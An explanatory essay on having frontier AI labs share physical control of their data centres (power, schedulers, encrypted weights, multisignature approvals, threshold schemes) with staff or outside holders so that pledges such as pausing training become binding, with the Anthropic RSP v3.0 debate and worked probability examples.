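# Sharing physical control of a frontier AI lab's compute with staff or outside enforcers to make its safety commitments binding

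## Why would a lab give up sole control of its own compute?

Sharing physical control of compute is a proposed way to make an AI company's safety promises binding. The company would give part of the control over its machines to people its executives cannot command. These could be groups of its own staff, the police or another authority in the country where the machines are, or some other outsider. If the executives later tried to break a promise to stop, those people could halt the machines or withhold an approval the machines need to run. No company appears to share control this way today.

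Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the most capable level. Their compute is the specialised chips on which they train and run those models, and the data centres that house the chips. Training produces weights, the numbers that make up a finished model, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model. Weights are files, so anyone with access to them can copy them. An outsider can, at least in principle, keep control of chips in a way that isn't possible with files, because a hall full of chips stays where it is, draws a great deal of electricity and needs people to look after it.

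The usual explanation is that a lab's leadership, the executives and board who can ordinarily direct its staff and assets, would give an outsider some control over its compute so that other people believe its safety commitments. Rivals deciding whether to slow down, governments deciding whether to regulate, and employees deciding whether to stay all give less weight to a promise that the lab can rewrite whenever it becomes inconvenient.

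### Giving up an option

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) define a commitment as a pledge to do or not do something in the future. They call it credible when the people it is meant to reassure believe the promiser will keep it. They write about how the United States could reassure rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, but the definitions also apply to companies. They also note a stricter test from game theory, in which people believe a commitment because keeping it will still be the rational choice when the time comes.

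Suppose a lab's leadership promises to stop training if a model passes some danger threshold, and a model then passes it. By then, the lab has already spent the money, rivals are perhaps a few months behind, the model may be the most valuable thing the company has ever made, and the evidence of danger is probably open to argument. Leadership gave up almost nothing by making the promise but would give up a great deal by keeping it, and everyone could see this in advance.

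The economist Thomas Schelling's classic answer, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), is that a party can gain by giving up some of its freedom of choice, because others will then believe commitments they would otherwise have doubted. For example, he counted the fact that a corporation can be sued as one of its privileges, since few people would lend to a borrower they could never take to court. An arrangement like this, which removes or penalises a later choice so that others can rely on a promise, is called a commitment device.

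Such arrangements differ in when a party bears the loss. A party that ties its hands arranges to face a penalty only if it breaks its word. The standard example in Patell and Guest is a government that makes a public promise, so that audiences at home and abroad can hold it to account. A party can also pay in advance. A state that mobilises troops in a crisis has spent the money whether or not it fights, and the spending is mainly evidence that it cares about the outcome. If a lab spent a billion dollars on safety research, it would be paying in advance. Observers would have some evidence of what the leadership wants, but the leadership would be just as free to break a promise as before. The lab would tie its hands if it signed a contract to forfeit a billion dollars for breaking the promise.

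Patell and Guest distinguish another class of measures, foreclosure guarantees, which are actions that make it difficult or impossible for the promiser to do what it promised not to do. Shared control of compute is meant to be one of these, but whether it is depends on the design, because a holder who can only complain can't stop the lab from breaking its commitment.

Two problems raised for states are reasons to want foreclosure, which removes the option of breaking a commitment, and not just a larger penalty. In the power shift problem, a penalty that looks heavy today may look trivial to a party that powerful AI has since made far richer or stronger. In the type shift problem, the decision-makers are replaced or come to want different things, perhaps because great power has come within their reach. Both problems seem to apply to labs with little alteration. A penalty that would ruin a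 company in 2026 might be negligible to the same company with a commanding lead, and a sincere chief executive may have a successor who doesn't share the commitment. A penalty has to grow with the prize to keep working, while an option that has really been removed is unavailable to whoever is in charge.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's promise to pause is a real example. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), a review written at the research organisation GovAI, describes how the policy worked. Anthropic defined levels of capability and matched each with a set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level. If it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment. Eleven other companies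 have since adopted similar frameworks, and regulation in California, New York and the European Union has built on them.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped the evaluation nonprofit METR develop and pitch if-then commitments in 2023, described how they generally work in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer or regulator names a tripwire capability, such as the ability to spread expertise in weapons of mass destruction, and the safeguards that must be in place once a model has it. If the safeguards aren't ready by then, the developer delays the model.

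Anthropic's original policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for instance if a clearly bad actor were scaling so recklessly as to threaten imminent global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, and would then put significant effort into making the case for regulation to the US government.

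On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of its safety policy and dropped the pledge to pause. Williams and Freund report two justifications. Anthropic argued that the level of risk depends on what all frontier developers do, so a company that slowed down alone would leave the lead to less responsible ones. It also argued that the old policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Some of the stronger measures, including security good enough to stop state-level attackers from stealing the weights, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added a public Risk Report every three to six months, along with a roadmap of safety goals that it says are not hard commitments.

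Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic, led the rewrite. His account, Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, appeared on the day of the release and is unusually frank about the second justification. He says he felt enormous pressure to find that the company's models lacked the relevant capabilities or that its safeguards were on track, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. He also says that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned in writing that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he could not steer towards the Sirens, and he holds Anthropic responsible for that impression.

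Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied beneath Karnofsky's post that the impression that the policy was binding had come from Anthropic's own employees, who he said had told him so on more than a dozen occasions. His main evidence was a 2023 exchange between a critic and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. The critic had complained that the policy did not make clear under what conditions Anthropic would actually pause, or for how long. Hubinger answered that the conditions were very clear and doubted that the critic had read the document. He said Anthropic would pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for the relevant level.

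Hubinger replied in 2026 that he had been defending the clarity of the text, and had not been addressing whether Anthropic might one day change it. He added that the plan behind such policies had always depended on governments turning them into regulation, which he now thinks extremely unlikely, and that version 3.0 relies on transparency instead. Habryka did not accept this. He said that what mattered in the end was whether Anthropic's leadership thought pausing was a good idea, because if it did not, it would change the policy. In his view, a company that can change a commitment at any time has not made a commitment. He compared the case to a website that promises never to share its users' private messages, then uses its right to change its privacy policy and shares them.

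Hubinger seems to be right about the text, which did state conditions. Habryka seems to be right about what an outsider could safely infer from it, which is what matters for a commitment device. However, Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time only in January 2025, says he cannot recall hearing such assurances himself and has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. He also rejects the idea that Anthropic could revise the policy on a whim, since he began pushing for the change in February 2025 and needed about a year. The policy was therefore hard to change, but only because he had to persuade people inside the company, whom the promise was supposed to bind.

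Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They still think the pledge had some effect, because it made deploying a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to the company's reputation. In the terms of the previous section, the pledge tied Anthropic's hands, but fairly weakly. Williams and Freund consider a dangerous deployment more likely now that the pledge is gone, though on balance they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise that the company would not have kept.

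In the same discussion, one commenter argued that everyone had foreseen that pausing would look like a bad idea in the middle of a race. In this commenter's view, the purpose of committing beforehand was to pause anyway, and to let rivals know this so that the race might never reach that point. The commenter compared this to nuclear deterrence, where the threat of retaliation is useful only before an attack and carrying it out afterward does no good. Another commenter, who disclaimed any authority to speak for Anthropic, thought that if a frontier company does pause, it will be because it would have wanted to anyway. If so, a written policy adds little when the company decides whether to pause. Karnofsky does not expect such a policy to lead any frontier company to make a significant unilateral pause.

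In August and September 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic paused training, and they declared these pauses themselves. The pauses are evidence that a lab's leadership will sometimes stop when it thinks it should, but not that it will stop when a promise requires it to and it would rather continue. A company that declares its own pause also ordinarily keeps the power to decide when the pause ends.

A lab that binds itself only by legal means can still break its safety commitments. If it writes them into its charter, its board can usually amend the charter with shareholders' agreement. If it puts itself under a nonprofit owner whose task is to enforce them, the nonprofit's board can decide not to. Such measures may still be worth having, but they leave the lab's operators running the compute while a board deliberates or a lawsuit proceeds. If a training run lasts months and a ruling takes a year,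 the run will be over before the court can stop it.

### What the lab would hand over

Under the proposal, the lab's leadership gives one or more holders, meaning people or bodies outside its command, a share of the physical control over a specified part of the lab's compute (the covered compute). Holders may have a power to stop, which lets them halt computing already under way, or a power to withhold consent, which means computing cannot start or continue without their approval. The lab still owns the machines, keeps its revenue and weights, and directs its research day to day. In most versions several holders have to act together, so that no single holder can shut the company down.

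The power to stop the machines and the power to withhold consent they need to run differ partly in who has to act. Someone with the power to stop them must notice a possible breach, decide that it is one, and act, possibly at night and against the advice of the company's lawyers. If the machines need that person's consent to run, they stop when the person does nothing. But they also stop when the person is ill, asleep or mistaken.

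The arrangement should prevent a lab's leaders from continuing to train or deploy a model after the condition under which they promised to stop has been met. The worst case is a quiet override, a breach that no outsider notices in time to respond. For example, an evaluation might return an alarming result on a Thursday. A small group of executives decides that the test was flawed, or amends the rule so that the result no longer counts, and the run continues over the weekend. By the time anyone outside the lab hears of it, the model is finished and its weights are saved to disk.

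Anthropic, by contrast, announced its policy revision the day it took effect and explained its reasons at length. Shared control might not have prevented the revision anyway. If the keyholders' job had been to enforce whatever policy was current, they would have followed the new one and kept giving their approval. Sharing control therefore binds a lab to its promise only if the keyholders enforce the promise as it stood when they received their powers, or if leadership cannot amend it without their consent.

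People who favour shared control can want three different things from it, and the differences matter for the choice of holder. They may want to prevent an override, to make it visible, or to make it costly. A little arithmetic helps to keep these apart. Let *B* be what leadership expects to gain from a breach that succeeds, *q* the chance that an attempted breach succeeds, *C* the cost that leadership suffers if outsiders catch it in time to respond, and *p* the chance that they do. On these crude assumptions a breach pays when

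*q* × *B* > *p* × *C*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a breach is worth 10 billion dollars, is sure to succeed (*q* = 1), and has a one-in-ten chance of coming to light in time (*p* = 0.1). The penalty (*C*) must then be at least 100 billion dollars to deter it, which is more than any plausible contract or scandal would impose. If the chance of exposure rises to nine in ten, a penalty of about 11 billion is enough. If it stays at one in ten but the holders' keys cut the chance of success to one in twenty, 5 billion is enough. In real cases too, prevention lowers *q*, visibility raises *p* and expense raises *C*, and improving one can make up for weakness in another.

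An observer who must countersign every large run, but has no right to refuse, can only make it more visible when leadership overrides a safety commitment. That could still be valuable, because leadership could not do so quietly unless the observer stayed silent. A staff group that will resign publicly if leadership goes ahead makes an override more damaging to the lab. To prevent one, someone must hold enough control that their refusal leaves the machines idle, and they must be able to afford to refuse. This is one reason to look outside the company, because whoever has to pay for a shutdown, whether the lab or the firm that rents it the chips, has a motive to delay ordering one.

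The inequality also reflects the power shift problem. *B* grows as models become more valuable, while a penalty fixed in 2026 does not, and a lab that has pulled far ahead may care less about its reputation. Prevention is less affected by these changes, provided that *q* is very small, because it does not depend on what leadership stands to lose. But the case against prevention is also the strongest of any of the goals, because keys block good changes of mind as well as bad ones. This is close to Karnofsky's general complaint about rigid commitments.

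### Where the idea comes from

No paper, forum post or comment appears to set out the full proposal that a single lab share control of its own machines with staff, a host country's authorities or some other outsider to make its safety promises binding. Published work discusses parts of the idea.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a similar role for staff. It describes one large project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most intellectual work), in which technical staff as well as the project's leaders can trigger an emergency pause. Because the project is centralised and not a company racing others, the design explains less about why leaders under competitive pressure would accept such a rule. Patell and Guest supply most of the theory, but they write about states, and they list escrow mechanisms among their more speculative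 options. Researchers who work on governance hardware built into chips have considered using it to make safety commitments binding at data centres, mostly for international agreements.

According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called in July 2026 for the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research and development through international coordination. These employees wanted the government to be able to set the speed of this work, but they may not want to hold a key to their lab's compute themselves, or be willing to use one.

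Some people want labs to be ready to pause but don't want to bind them to it. A post on LessWrong, *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab*, asks that every new employee be told that the company's default plan is to pause at some point, and that their equity might then tank. The post does not require the company to declare in advance that it would stop now if all the other leading developers agreed to stop, because where to stop is a judgement call and further scaling has scientific value. This approach relies on a lab's culture rather than on shared physical control of its compute. The two could support each other, because employees who have expected a pause since their first day would probably be more willing to use a power to stop than employees who see a pause as a catastrophe for their savings.

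No frontier lab appears to have put any of its compute under shared physical control. Williams and Freund list the safeguards that Anthropic retains in version 3.0: an officer who oversees compliance, an anonymous channel through which staff can report violations, a yearly outside review of the main procedural commitments, and unredacted Risk Reports for staff with regular clearance. These safeguards make a breach easier to detect, but they don't give anyone outside leadership's command any physical control over the compute.

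## What does physical control of a data centre consist of, and who has it now?

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies, so they could not hand over control of it by themselves. A utility or a generating plant supplies the electricity, and on some campuses another firm owns the buildings. Several parties therefore already share physical control, though not to enforce safety promises. A lab that wanted to give an outsider some control would have to decide which part, and if it rents its compute, the company it rents from would have to agree.

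Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list what governments would need for a coordinated halt in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They judge that shutting down AI systems is "relatively technically straightforward" as long as the systems run only in data centres. They also see no technological hurdle to controls at the level of the data centre, such as kill-switches for chips or limits on the links between them. They rate controls that rely on software, or on special features inside the chips, as far less ready. Stopping one activity while leaving the rest running is harder than shutting everything down, and generally requires control closer to the chips.

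### From the fence to the keys

Someone who controls only the site's fence, gates and guards can't stop much straight away, because staff elsewhere can run the machines remotely. But closing the gates keeps repair technicians out. In a cluster of many thousands of chips, some part fails almost every day, so a large training run would probably slow down over days or weeks, as would the work of every other customer in the building. Repairs can resume once the gates reopen. Controlling the site matters mainly because it gives access to the breakers and the machines.

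Cutting the electricity stops the whole building. A utility that cuts only the grid supply may achieve little at first, since batteries typically carry the load for minutes, and generators, where a site has enough of them, carry it for as long as the fuel lasts. If the holder cuts the backup supply too, the chips stop within seconds. A sudden cut usually destroys only the work done since the last checkpoint, a copy of the half-trained model that training programs save regularly so that the run can resume from it. However, restarting a large site can take hours or days, some equipment may not restart, and every other customer in the building loses service too. Losing a large site's demand all at once can also disturb the local grid, so a careful holder would shut the site down in stages. Each of the three largest sites can draw more than the 800 megawatts or so that the city of San Diego uses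 on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a ranking by a research organisation that tracks AI hardware.

Whoever runs the cooling plant can also stop the chips, even if nobody meant to give them that ability. Without cooling, densely packed chips slow down or switch themselves off within minutes to avoid overheating. There seems little reason to cut the cooling rather than the electricity, since the effect is much the same and the risk of damage is higher.

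A data centre's external network links carry customers' requests, administrators' commands and the traffic of any training run spread over several sites. Whoever controls these links can cut them in seconds and restore them almost as fast. Cutting them interrupts service to all customers who depend on them, but a training run that fits inside the building can continue with nobody outside able to watch it. Internal links connect the chips to one another. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results continually, so restricting these links could make large runs impractical within minutes, while smaller groups of chips keep serving customers. Whoever controls the links can lift the restriction about as quickly if they set it up in advance.

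Machine administrators can switch off individual machines, lock people out and install software. On rented machines, the landlord normally keeps the lowest level of this control and the lab runs its own software on top. An administrator can shut off one customer's machines in seconds or minutes without affecting anyone else's, and the customer can resume work from a checkpoint once the machines are back on. But an administrator can often change what the machines do, and perhaps see what is on them.

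The job scheduler is the program that assigns chips to tasks. Whoever controls it can refuse to start a training run or cancel one in seconds, and other users may not notice. The lab can put the job back in the queue just as easily. The scheduler is the most precise lever and probably the weakest, because administrators can start a program without it and staff can describe a training run as something else. Barnett and colleagues warn that software controls may be easier to subvert than other kinds.

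Finally, a lab can encrypt its stored weights so that a machine needs a key to load them. Whoever holds the key can prevent a stored model from starting by withholding it, provided that no unencrypted copy exists elsewhere. Machines that have already loaded the model keep running until they restart. Releasing the key reverses the refusal at once, and other customers are unaffected throughout, but if everyone loses the key, the weights can't be recovered. A new training run has no stored weights to unlock, so the key matters only if the lab has to reload an encrypted checkpoint. A lab could also make its machines fetch a new key every few hours, which would let the key holder stop running machines within that time. This works only if the software discards the old key, which is one reason for interest in chips with built-in locks.

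### Control without access to the models

Control of a data centre includes the power to stop the machines, to choose what runs on them, to read the weights, code and data they contain, and to withhold consent. Different people or organisations often hold these powers. For example, an electricity company can cut off a lab's supply without being able to read its files, and an auditor may be able to read many of those files but have no way to stop the machines.

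| Who | Can stop computing under way? | Can withhold consent? | Can direct the machines or read what is on them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity company | Yes, if the site has no backup or the backup runs out | Only by refusing to reconnect the site | No |
| Cloud company that owns the machines | Yes | Yes | Partly; how much it can read is in dispute |
| Technician with access to the hall | Yes, machine by machine | No | Not by right; what a skilled intruder could read is in dispute |
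| Holder of one required part of a key | Not until the machines need the key again | Yes | No, if the key never leaves a protected device |
| Auditor with a read-only account | No | No | Can read whatever the account covers |

A holder doesn't need to direct the machines or read the data on them to enforce a promise to stop. That should make shared control easier for a lab to accept, because a holder who can only halt a training run can't use the machines to train their own model.

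The power to stop already exists at practically every data centre, because each has breakers that somebody can reach. The power to withhold consent mostly has to be built, because machines keep running by default when nobody does anything. Engineers would have to make the machines depend on a regular approval that is hard to fake.

### Who owns the machines

Cloud companies own virtually all of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). In 2026 OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, also has a large contract with Microsoft, and added CoreWeave and SpaceX in 2026. According to the filing for its stock market flotation, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026), Anthropic must pay at least 110 billion dollars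 to Amazon by 2036, 114.5 billion to Google by 2033, and 44.9 billion to Microsoft. It owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity, so it would presumably keep paying for machines that a holder had stopped at its own request.

SpaceX is an unusual data centre landlord because it also owns an AI lab that competes with its tenants. It bought xAI, now called SpaceXAI, and with it the Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 data centres near Memphis, Tennessee. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. The agreements could cost Anthropic up to 120.5 billion dollars into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). SpaceX has also agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October 2026. SpaceX therefore directly controls SpaceXAI's machines and could switch off some of the machines Anthropic uses.

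Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab mostly use machines that their parent companies own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's holdings at roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind used about half of Google's AI compute in 2025, with anything from a third to two-thirds plausible. Google rents out much of the rest, some of it to Anthropic. Meta's lab probably also had about half of its parent's compute, while systems that recommend posts and advertisements used most of the remainder. Meta has also signed contracts to rent more compute from other companies. At sites that Google or Meta owns, there is no landlord who could share control of the machines, so another outside party would have to do it. If that party could only cut off the electricity, doing so could also shut down advertising systems or other companies' work.

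A lab may not control all the compute it pays for. Cloud companies sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their own services. Epoch AI notes that the lab may lack operational control over the machines running those services and be unable to switch them to research. An agreement to put "the lab's compute" under shared control would have to state whether it covers these machines.

This could change, because Anthropic's filing also disclosed plans to set up its own data centres (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A lab that owns a site can share control of it without asking a cloud company, but it also loses an existing check, because it no longer has a landlord who could refuse to run its machines.

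### How much is outside the United States

Fairly little frontier AI compute seems to be outside the United States. The five largest sites that Epoch AI tracks are all American: Colossus 2, Amazon's campus for Anthropic at New Carlisle in Indiana, Oracle's for OpenAI at Abilene in Texas, Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's Fairwater in Atlanta. Epoch AI covers 99 sites, most of them American, and the foreign examples it gives are two sites in Malaysia. The five sites that it expects to be largest when complete are also all American.

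None of the five labs appears to publish what share of its compute is abroad. The nearest public figures, in Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, cover clusters of all owners. It maps an older Epoch AI dataset and puts 77.6% of the performance of clusters with known locations in the United States, 10.8% in China and less than 12% everywhere else. These percentages are rough, because the dataset, which Epoch AI has since retired, covered only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's capacity in March 2025. They also don't separate training from serving customers. Serving is probably more spread out, because cloud companies offer the labs' models from many regions.

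For most frontier compute, the host country (where the data centre stands) is also the home country (whose law governs the lab). A lab that wanted a foreign authority to be able to stop its main training runs would probably have to move many machines abroad first.

### What control of one site is worth

A hypothetical lab has four sites that hold 40, 30, 20 and 10% of its compute, and it plans a 90-day training run across all of them. Under ideal scaling, the run's speed is proportional to the number of chips working on it. If the 20% site shuts on the first day, the other 80% of the fleet has to do the same work, which takes 90 ÷ 0.8 = 112.5 days. If only the smallest site shuts that day, the run takes 100 days. If the two largest sites shut, it takes 300 days, because only 30% of the fleet is left.

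It also matters when the holders act. If they shut down a share *s* of the fleet after *t* days, the whole run takes

*t* + (90 − *t*) ÷ (1 − *s*) days.

Shutting the two largest sites on day 60 therefore makes the run last 160 days, not 300. On these assumptions, only someone who controls all four sites can be certain of stopping the run, and someone who controls only the smallest can delay it by at most ten days. Ten days might be enough for outsiders to discover a quiet override and react, but probably not to solve the safety problem that led to the promise.

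A single site could realistically hold 40% of a lab's compute. Epoch AI's central estimates are that, at the end of 2025, Amazon's Indiana campus had the computing power of about 470,000 Nvidia H100s (a common AI chip) and Anthropic's whole fleet had the equivalent of 1.19 million. If Anthropic was the only user of the campus, as seems likely, it had about 40% of its compute there. Given Epoch AI's range for the fleet, the share could be anywhere from about 27% to 56%.

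Losing a site can delay a training run much more than it would if clusters scaled ideally. Links between distant sites are far slower than links within one, so a lab has good reason to keep tightly connected work on a single campus, and closing that campus may halt the run. The remaining machines may also be the wrong type. Anthropic uses Nvidia chips, Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs, and engineers can't quickly move a run tuned for one of these to another. Even with identical chips, they have to return to the last checkpoint and divide the model among fewer machines. If the only copy of that checkpoint was at the closed site, they have to start again.

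However, a lab rarely gives its whole fleet to one training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about half of its compute budget on research and development in 2025. Much of the rest went to serving users. A lab that lost 20% of its chips could move others from experiments or customers to the run and perhaps still finish it on time. It might also rent replacements. To judge how much leverage a site provides, whoever controls it therefore needs to know what other work the lab could switch off, and the lab has little reason to volunteer that information.

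### People near the machines could take the weights

Anyone who needs physical access to the chips for their share of control may also gain access to the weights. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that a lab's weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them. Anthropic's policy at the time promised protection against corporate espionage teams, and copies of its models were running in many data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka reasoned that people with unrestricted access to the machines could extract the weights if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered it. He didn't think accepting this risk was especially reckless, but he objected that Anthropic had promised not to accept it.

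Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied the same protections in cloud environments as elsewhere and had made no exceptions. Karnofsky replied that the policy had explicitly excluded "sophisticated insiders", which he took to include people outside the company with authorised access. He also doubted that executives at the cloud companies would approve such a theft. Habryka estimated a roughly 6% chance that any of the three would think an attempt worth the risk within a year.

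Habryka and Karnofsky never agreed on who counted as an insider. Habryka thought Karnofsky's definition covered 2,000 to 3,000 people, when he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky did not believe that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. Habryka answered that access to the machines was what mattered, since thieves don't need authorisation. Cloud companies build systems meant to keep their own staff out of customers' data, but outsiders can't easily tell how well these would hold up against a skilled team with unlimited access to the hardware. Version 3.0 has since replaced the policy they were arguing about, but it doesn't change who has physical access to the servers.

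Their disagreement over how many people have access matters for shared control, because each new holder with access adds to the risk that the model's weights leak. Suppose that each person with access has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the weights in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is then about 10% with 100 people and about 86% with 2,000. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and the independence is unrealistic. A single leak would be enough to defeat the purpose of shared control, because whoever received the weights could run the model on machines that no holder controls.

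This is a reason to give holders control over the outer layers where possible. A person who can cut the power from a substation doesn't need to enter the hall. Someone checking that the machines have stopped may need to go in, but the lab could keep the door shut until the power is off. By then the chips' working memory would have lost its contents, and the copies left in storage could all be encrypted.

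## How can control be divided so that no one group can act alone?

If a lab gave one outsider sole control over its machines, that person could stop the company out of spite, by mistake or for money. Leadership would also need to win over only one person to break its promise. A lab can reduce both dangers by dividing control among several holders.

### Two keys, several signatures and a divided secret

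The oldest way to divide control is the two-person rule, under which two people each have a key or a code and nothing happens unless both use it. A lab could put the breakers for a training hall in a steel cabinet with two locks and give one key to a safety officer and the other to an outside auditor, so that neither could cut the power alone. But if one of them loses the key or refuses to come, the cabinet stays shut. A threshold scheme, or k-of-n rule, reduces this risk by letting any k of the n holders act together. For example, a 3-of-5 scheme still works when two holders are missing.

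Multisignature approval is a threshold scheme for digital instructions. Each holder keeps a private key, a secret number that can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Suppose the lab writes a request to run a particular training program on particular machines until 1 March. The holders who agree sign it, and the machines start only after counting enough valid signatures. Nobody has to hand over a key, the signatures show who approved what, and changing even one word of the request invalidates them all. The weak point is the program that counts the signatures, because an administrator who can replace it can start the machines without the holders' approval.

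Secret sharing is for cases where there is one secret to protect, such as the key that unlocks a model's encrypted weights. It would be unwise just to cut the key into pieces, since each piece would give away some of the digits and the loss of any piece would ruin the key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a better method in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while one point doesn't. Here is a 2-of-3 version with a very small secret, the number 7:

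1. The person who sets up the scheme does all the arithmetic on a clock face with eleven numbers, 0 to 10, so that 11 counts as 0, 12 as 1, and so on.
2. That person picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line *f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x*. The secret is the line's height at *x* = 0.
3. The first holder gets the height at *x* = 1, which is 10. The second gets the height at *x* = 2, which is 13, or 2 on the clock. The third gets the height at *x* = 3, which is 16, or 5 on the clock.
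4. When the first two holders want the secret, they subtract their numbers to find the slope: 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 on the clock. They then step back from *x* = 1 to *x* = 0 and get 10 − 3 = 7.

The first holder knows only that the line has height 10 at *x* = 1. The secret could be 0 with a slope of 10, or 1 with a slope of 9, and so on up to 10 with a slope of 0. All eleven secrets fit equally well, so one share gives its holder no information about the secret. For a threshold of three, the scheme uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine. In general, a threshold of *k* uses a polynomial with *k* − 1 random coefficients. In practice, the number of positions on the clock is a prime dozens of digits long.

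However, whoever combines the shares sees the whole secret. An executive who is in the room when the holders first unlock the weights could copy the key and never need the holders again. Secret sharing is therefore best for a key that people rarely use, such as a backup, or one that they assemble only inside a device that never reveals it. Multisignature is better for weekly approvals, because the holders reveal only a signature.

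### Approval that runs out

A data centre normally runs until someone stops it. To stop it from a distance, holders must get an order to the machines, and leadership controls most of the route, including the network and the staff who would carry out the order. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) argues that a remote stop command for chips won't work for this reason, because the owner controls what information reaches a chip and can block the command. It argues that the only reliable remote off-switch is a licence that lapses unless someone renews it. Holders can then stop the chips by withholding approval, which leaves no order for leadership to block.

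This argument is weaker for a lab's known data centres than for missing chips, because someone at the breaker can cut the power without sending a signal. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), James Petrie calls direct physical control of data centres the most straightforward way to govern compute, and he designs his off-switch mainly for chips in places with little oversight. Still, leadership can lock a door or delay a visitor, and if the chips need renewed approvals to keep running, the delay works against leadership.

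The choice also changes how many holders leadership would have to persuade or frighten to break its promise. If the machines run only while five of seven holders approve, leadership would need five, because any three can halt the machines by doing nothing. It would need only three if the machines run until five of seven order a stop, because the other four would be too few to order one.

A refusal takes effect only when the current approval expires. With weekly approvals, holders who change their minds just after signing have to wait almost seven days, and the average wait is three and a half. Shorter approvals reduce the wait but make an accidental halt more likely. Petrie suggests that licences last for days, which leaves time to send new ones by satellite or carry them in on a storage device if the network fails. A lab could also combine weekly approvals for ordinary disagreements with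 a breaker for emergencies.

### How many of seven should have to agree?

Suppose that a lab has seven holders who decide independently. When leadership makes a request that its promise forbids, each holder has a 0.3 chance of wrongly consenting. When the request is proper, each has a 0.9 chance of consenting, since some will be ill, unreachable or too cautious. If *p* is the chance that one holder consents, the chance that exactly *i* of the seven do is

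C(7, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)⁷⁻ⁱ,

where C(7, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people out of seven. For a 5-of-7 rule and a wrongful request, the chance of exactly five consents is 21 × 0.3⁵ × 0.7², or 2.5%. Adding the chances of six and seven consents gives 2.9%. The same sum gives the other figures:

| Approvals needed | Wrongful requests that pass | Proper requests that pass |
|---|---|---|
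| 3 of 7 | 35.3% | 99.98% |
| 4 of 7 | 12.6% | 99.7% |
| 5 of 7 | 2.9% | 97.4% |
| 6 of 7 | 0.4% | 85.0% |
| 7 of 7 | 0.02% | 47.8% |

On these invented numbers, a 5-of-7 rule looks like the best compromise. Requiring five approvals instead of four stops more than three-quarters of the wrongful requests that would have passed, but blocks about another one in 43 proper requests. Requiring all seven blocks more than half of all proper requests. A 3-of-7 rule is slightly worse at stopping wrongful requests than a single holder, who would let through 30%.

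These figures assume that the holders make their mistakes independently. If they always err together, 30% of wrongful requests pass whatever the threshold, because all seven votes are the same. Real groups fall in between. Suppose that on one wrongful request in ten, all seven rely on the same misleading report and vote as a block, still erring 30% of the time, and that otherwise they judge independently. The 5-of-7 rule then lets through 5.6% instead of 2.9%, and no threshold can bring the figure below 3%. Past a certain point, a lab would gain more from holders with separate sources of information than from another required signature, but that separation is hard to achieve if several of them work in the same building.

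Leadership may also repeat a wrongful request. If it made the same request ten times to a 5-of-7 group, and the holders judged it afresh each time, the group would have about a 25% chance of approving it at least once. The rules should probably require new evidence before a second vote. With renewals, the risk is instead that the holders will refuse an honest request. A 90-day run with weekly approvals needs about 13 of them, and a 5-of-7 group has only a 71% chance of granting every one at the first attempt. If the holders can vote a second time before an approval lapses, and the second vote is independent of the first, the chance rises to 99%.

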